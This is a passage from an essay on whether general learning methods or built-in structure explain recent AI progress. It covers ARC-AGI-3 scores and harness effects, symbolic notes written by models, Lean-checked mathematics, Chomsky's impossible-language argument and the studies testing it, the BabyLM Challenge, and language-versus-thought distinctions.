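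For about five years, scaling made little progress on the puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and LLMs without extra reasoning still do badly. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet had been right that predicting more text wouldn't be enough, but reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering, which eventually worked, are also general methods.

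High scores on the early puzzles may also come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that developers had trained models on huge numbers of them, whether or not they meant to. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to the colours by the numbers that ARC-AGI uses, although nothing in its prompt had mentioned ARC-AGI or the numbering.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to find out what a handful of possible actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". People can solve every game, and the designers checked that a program pressing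 buttons at random for a million steps couldn't get past any level except the easy first one.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took when they first saw it. A model that wins by trying everything therefore gets little credit, and a score of 1% doesn't mean that a model won 1% of the games. Thinking doesn't lower the score. Because every action changes the game, a player can run the experiments that Pearl's observer can't.

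Models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The foundation reviewed 160 of their attempts and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which the model correctly identified what an action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole. Marcus had already made a very similar criticism.

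### One model with two scores

In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Chollet had expected a leading model to master the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. A Hacker News commenter quoted him as saying it had happened about twice as fast as he expected.

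The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps during a test and what actions it can take. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

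OpenAI had already found how much this mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), gives the details. Under the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again from a list of past actions and some short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

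Memory mattered more for Astra than long deliberation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness and maximum effort, it scored 62.7%. Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many people did, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. With that harness, the rise from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous for two months.

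ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores for the newest models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because human players can remember their plan from one move to the next. The adapter only adds memory, which is a very general method, and contains no knowledge of games or objects.

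A different harness, Schema, makes a better case for built-in structure. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With Schema, a model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and what properties they have. Then it writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with a better memory. Schema reran the games that went badly with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, but that can't account for much of a 57-point difference. As of July, this procedure, which people had designed around objects and rules, had improved that model's score more than anything else anyone had tried.

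By September, Astra no longer needed it. This is the pattern in "The Bitter Lesson", except that the general system caught up in weeks rather than years. Results on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles followed a similar course over the year. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver from ideas in cognitive science, without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the contest in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, more than either could alone. According to Faisal, a small network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, later scored 35.69%, and Yi-Chia Chen won the year's contest with 91.25%.

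### Who put the symbols there?

ARC Prize also noticed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand to track the pieces. In one game its notes began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", giving the level, the position of a hub and other details. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often to great hostility. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is.

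Marcus has a good claim to part of the credit. He said that a system would need explicit models of its situation to deal with new problems, and Astra, the first LLM to do well on these games, writes such models down. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also fit his account. But he said that designers would have to build in the machinery, and nobody is known to have done that for Astra. It could have learned to write these models in training, because LLMs learn from text that is full of algebra, code and game notation, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever helps. Short, exact notes help a model that can carry only its own notes from move to move.

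OpenAI could settle some of this by describing the system. Outsiders could also try altering the notes in the middle of a game. If Astra then played according to the altered notes, the symbols would be helping to determine its play. If it played as before, they would be closer to a commentary, and the model it used to play would be somewhere in the network.

People make a similar claim about reasoning models, which many describe as the System 2 that deep learning lacked. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-documented case. In January 2025 the company trained an LLM that had only learned to predict text by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a set format without showing it how to reason. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its earlier steps, and its score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. Psychology had described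 slow, deliberate thinking, but it didn't supply the mechanism here. R1-Zero didn't start from nothing, though, because the text it had learned to predict included a great deal of human reasoning. Kahneman's objection also still stands, since a System 2 doesn't provide the common sense that he placed in System 1.

Lean is harder for supporters of general methods to explain away. It is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and people designed its rules based on formal logic. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematics in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that it might be a step towards general intelligence or just "clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". A network that proposes proofs, combined with a symbolic program that checks them, is a neurosymbolic system by any ordinary definition.

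Lean's role, however, resembles that of the rules in AlphaGo Zero. It determines which steps are valid and leaves the model to find the ideas. Not every result went through Lean, either. In *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the Xena Project reported that about 45% of OpenAI's papers had computer-checkable proofs. Lean may still have been important in training, which OpenAI hasn't described. Marcus's doubt about how far the success will spread is reasonable for a different reason, which is that no equivalent of Lean exists for questions about drying clothes or what a friend probably wants, so a model that learns from exact checking has much less to learn from there.

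### Right answers and wrong rules

All these scores count correct answers or efficient moves. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long argued that this isn't enough, because a system can get the right answer without understanding the idea the test was supposed to measure. Suppose a puzzle's rule is "keep the largest object", and in every example the largest object also has the colour with the highest code number. A model that chooses objects by code number will look as if it understands size.

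Mitchell and her colleagues checked for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in the ARC format that tests each concept, such as "inside" or "same", in many different ways. They asked people and models for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the puzzles came as text, the best models matched people on answers, but their rules relied on surface shortcuts more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often. When the puzzles came as images, the models got far fewer answers right, but they often stated the correct rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' abstract reasoning on text and underestimated it on images.

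Shortcuts should work less well in ARC-AGI-3. A wrong idea about a game wastes moves, and one that happens to work on the first level will probably fail when a later level adds something new. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be difficult with a badly mistaken model of the game. Mitchell's question is still worth testing directly, since Astra writes its rules down and ARC Prize has the games' code to compare them with.

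## What language models show about linguistics and human learning

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text without giving it a grammar, and it learned to write fluent English. This is strong evidence that engineers don't need linguistics to build a system that uses language. But such a system may not explain how people learn and use language, just as a pocket calculator multiplies correctly but explains little about how a child does.

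### AI Debate 3

Both questions came up at AI Debate 3, which Marcus and Boucher held on 23 December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *What we learned about AI and deep learning in 2022*, the linguist Noam Chomsky, who spoke first, granted that deep learning is useful for tasks such as transcription, but said that we learn nothing from it about language, thought or what it is to be human. His reason was that the systems don't distinguish possible languages from impossible ones, meaning languages that break rules all human languages seem to follow. He said that "the more the systems are improved the deeper the failure becomes."

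Other speakers were more interested in engineering. The computer scientist Jeff Clune asked why anyone should add structure when each GPT model had fewer flaws than the last and OpenAI had used "the same playbook, just scaled up". According to *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022), Choi replied that ChatGPT was no larger than GPT-3 and that the difference was a huge amount of human feedback. Clune put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at 30%, and Marcus offered to bet against him. Dileep George of DeepMind compared scaling to airships, which for a time seemed to be outpacing aeroplanes. Marcus (2022) noted in *An epic AI Debate* that George and Chomsky both wanted more effort to understand human intelligence, George because he was worried about how to reach general intelligence and Chomsky because he cared about the human mind for its own sake.

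### How children learn from so little

Chomsky's theory starts from how little evidence children get. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears this could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, or the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work when a sentence has only one "is". But the first rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged three to five made various mistakes with such questions, but never that one. Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would rule out the simpler rule, so they must be born with a bias towards rules about phrases. He calls what they are born with universal grammar.

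*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two studies that tested neural networks on the same choice. In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on phrases. So, at least in this case, a general learner can acquire the right preference without a built-in grammar.

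The psychologist Steven Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that LLMs are genuine theories of language, built from graded computations and memorised constructions, and that they undermine strong claims that language is innate. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Piantadosi made the broader claim that they undermine "virtually every strong claim" of that kind.

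The best answer to him is that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than LLMs do. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) make this point in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, and say this is the mystery linguists want to explain. Chomsky's argument assumes that children hear relatively little language, so the success of a model that has read trillions of words can't refute it. A much better test would be whether a small model can learn grammar from only as many words as a child hears.

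Even then, Chomsky's objection about impossible languages would still apply. If a model learns every kind of language equally well, it can't explain why human languages have so much in common.

### Teaching GPT-2 impossible languages

When Chomsky made this objection, there was little evidence for or against it. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested it by rewriting a large collection of English text in twelve impossible ways and training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, from scratch on each version. They made three kinds of change:

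- **Shuffling.** Some versions put every sentence in a new random order. Others used one fixed order for all sentences of the same length, or rearranged words only within small groups.
- **Reversing.** The whole sentence, or everything after a marker, runs backwards.
- **Counting.** The ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural moves four places to the right, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

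The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles that depended on sentence length. Shuffling within small groups did less harm. Reversed English and the counting rules were almost as easy to learn as normal English, but a closer test showed that the model learned to expect the verb ending more reliably in its natural place than where the counting rules put it.

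Kallini and colleagues think the model prefers English because related words are usually near each other, which helps a system that predicts each word from the ones before it. This inductive bias isn't a grammar, and it could be useful for many things besides language.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argued that any learner would struggle with some of the languages in the 2024 study. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They thought it mattered more that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who had worked on the 2024 study, replied that all the impossible versions were harder to learn than English. They also doubted that people would find impossible languages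 much harder than real ones. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

Results from other languages make it less clear whether GPT-2 learns real languages more easily than impossible ones. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested GPT-2 on 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language was easier than all its altered versions throughout training; in Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring words made no significant difference. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so no level of difficulty separated the real languages from the impossible ones.

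Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference for real languages. They altered nine languages in six ways each, and the real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what you'd expect by chance. They had split the text into words differently and changed some training settings, which they admit could have affected the result. They also argue that a real difference between possible and impossible languages shouldn't depend on such details. That is a reasonable standard, and the results so far don't meet it. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, GPT-2 small had a much higher final loss on reversed text than on natural text (1.81 against 0.83), though from only one training run of each.

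Most of these changes affect bigger models less. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For the rule that counts four words, the smallest model's perplexity was 2.2% higher than for the matching natural version, and the largest model's was 1.2% higher. For random shuffles, the difference grew from 34% to 39%. Another model, Llama 3.2, did very slightly better on reversed English than on normal English.

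This is close to what Chomsky predicted, as long as the impossible language has a pattern to find. But Jia and colleagues used models already trained on trillions of words of ordinary text, then trained them on altered text. An adult who knows English can also learn to read it backwards, and we wouldn't conclude much from that about how infants learn language.

Language models make some distinction between possible and impossible human languages, contrary to Chomsky's claim. But their distinctions match human languages only loosely, so they don't yet explain why languages are the way they are. The evidence does support Futrell and Mahowald's more modest conclusion that language can be learned with biases that are soft preferences and aren't specific to language, though children's biases may be different.

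### A child's share of words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to earlier research cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At the upper rate, a child has heard 91 million words by age 13, so 100 million is a generous round estimate.

Alibaba reported training Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 for every word the child has heard. The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because its data covered 119 languages and dialects, computer code and a large share of what people have written, while a child mostly has to learn to speak. A child can also see, touch things and ask questions.

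The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a limited amount of text. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the "Strict" track or 10 million in "Strict-Small", and under the current rules they may go through the data at most ten times. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

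Small models do surprisingly well. Winners of the first contest beat Llama 2, which had trained on vastly more text, on the contest's own tests, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The latest full results are in Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. This table gives average scores on the language tasks, where the baselines are models that the organisers trained for comparison:

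| Track | Winner | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small (10 million words) | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction (learning with a teacher model) | 54.4 | 54.1 |

The previous year's winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, served as a baseline in the Strict track and beat every entry. On BLiMP alone, some entries scored close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The 2026 contest has a new multilingual track. When *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared in September, the best score on English BLiMP in that track was 80.75%.

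These results weaken the argument from scarce evidence, because a general learner can pick up a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. They don't refute it, because the models train on clean text instead of having to pick words out of speech, they go through that text up to ten times, and they still make basic grammar mistakes.

Copying how children learn has helped less than one might hope. The most popular idea in 2025 was again curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easier material. But Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries changed the model's architecture or its training objective. The Strict winner was trained to restore hidden words in text, and the Strict-Small winner's training focused on the words that were hardest for it to predict. In the interaction track, the winning model wrote story endings and was trained by reinforcement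 learning on a larger model's scores. This resembles a child learning from an adult, though the larger model had been trained on far more than 100 million words.

Speech addressed to children doesn't reliably help either. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia as training data in English, French and German, with inconsistent results. In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026), it improved judgements of grammar in models that learned one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning. Curricula have had some success. A small model trained with one was among the top entries in a Chinese contest with 18 teams (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

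Building a bias towards human-like languages into a model would test Chomsky's idea more directly. McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried something like this in 2025, but Bowers and Mitchell say it didn't make the model much more efficient with data. Bowers and Mitchell still think innate biases are what LLMs lack, but if so, nobody has yet found the right ones to build in.

### What children find out for themselves

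The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks comparing an LLM with a child is a mistake. She regards LLMs as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know. Children also learn from other people, but they spend much of their time exploring and finding out how the world works.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik described an experiment on this difference in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They asked people and models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is associated with a compass but doesn't help, while a teapot has a round base to trace. Across problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. The models ranged from about 8% to about 75%, and GPT-4 scored highest.

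GPT-4's score was already close to the children's, so the experiment is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The experiment also gave the models options to choose from, whereas a child playing with a teapot may discover its uses without being asked. The interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 are closer to what Gopnik means by exploring, and the best models now do very well on them. However, these models learned to explore after being trained on much of what people had written, while children start exploring before they can read.

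### Using language well

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, offers a way to describe what LLMs learned first and what came later. It distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding what other people want. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where studies show that some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic or play chess.

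The BabyLM results show the same split. The small models in the 2025 contest learned much of English grammar, but Charpentier and colleagues report scores near 50% on a test of basic world knowledge, about what guessing would give. Models trained on 100 million words were also far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

Large language models had strong formal competence by the time of GPT-3, and critics have had to look for stranger tests. One such test is the question of whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about how the verb might work.

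The functional gap has closed unevenly, and furthest in formal reasoning, where models now prove new theorems. Models have also become much better at keeping track of a situation since GPT-2 gave the wrong location for clothes left at the dry cleaner's, as Astra's notes on its games show. Progress in understanding other people is harder to judge because no tool can check it the way Lean checks proofs. Mahowald and colleagues were right to expect that predicting text would not be enough for functional competence. They suggested that models might need separate parts for language and thought, which designers could build or training could produce. As far as is known, developers have mostly added human feedback, reinforcement learning and tools.

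Few language researchers expected general methods to get this far. In mid-2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed several hundred of them for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would eventually solve practically any important problem in their field, although respondents guessed that 47% would. About half thought that solving such problems would require explicit linguistic structure. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science.

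That last forecast has four years left, but it looks doubtful. DeepSeek describes no such inspiration in its account of R1-Zero, and the leading American companies publish too little for anyone to check whether their systems had any. Reinforcement learning does owe something to Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 work on conditioning, published 50 years before the survey. But that work influenced LLMs only through decades of computer science, and few of the 61% were probably thinking of research on animal conditioning.
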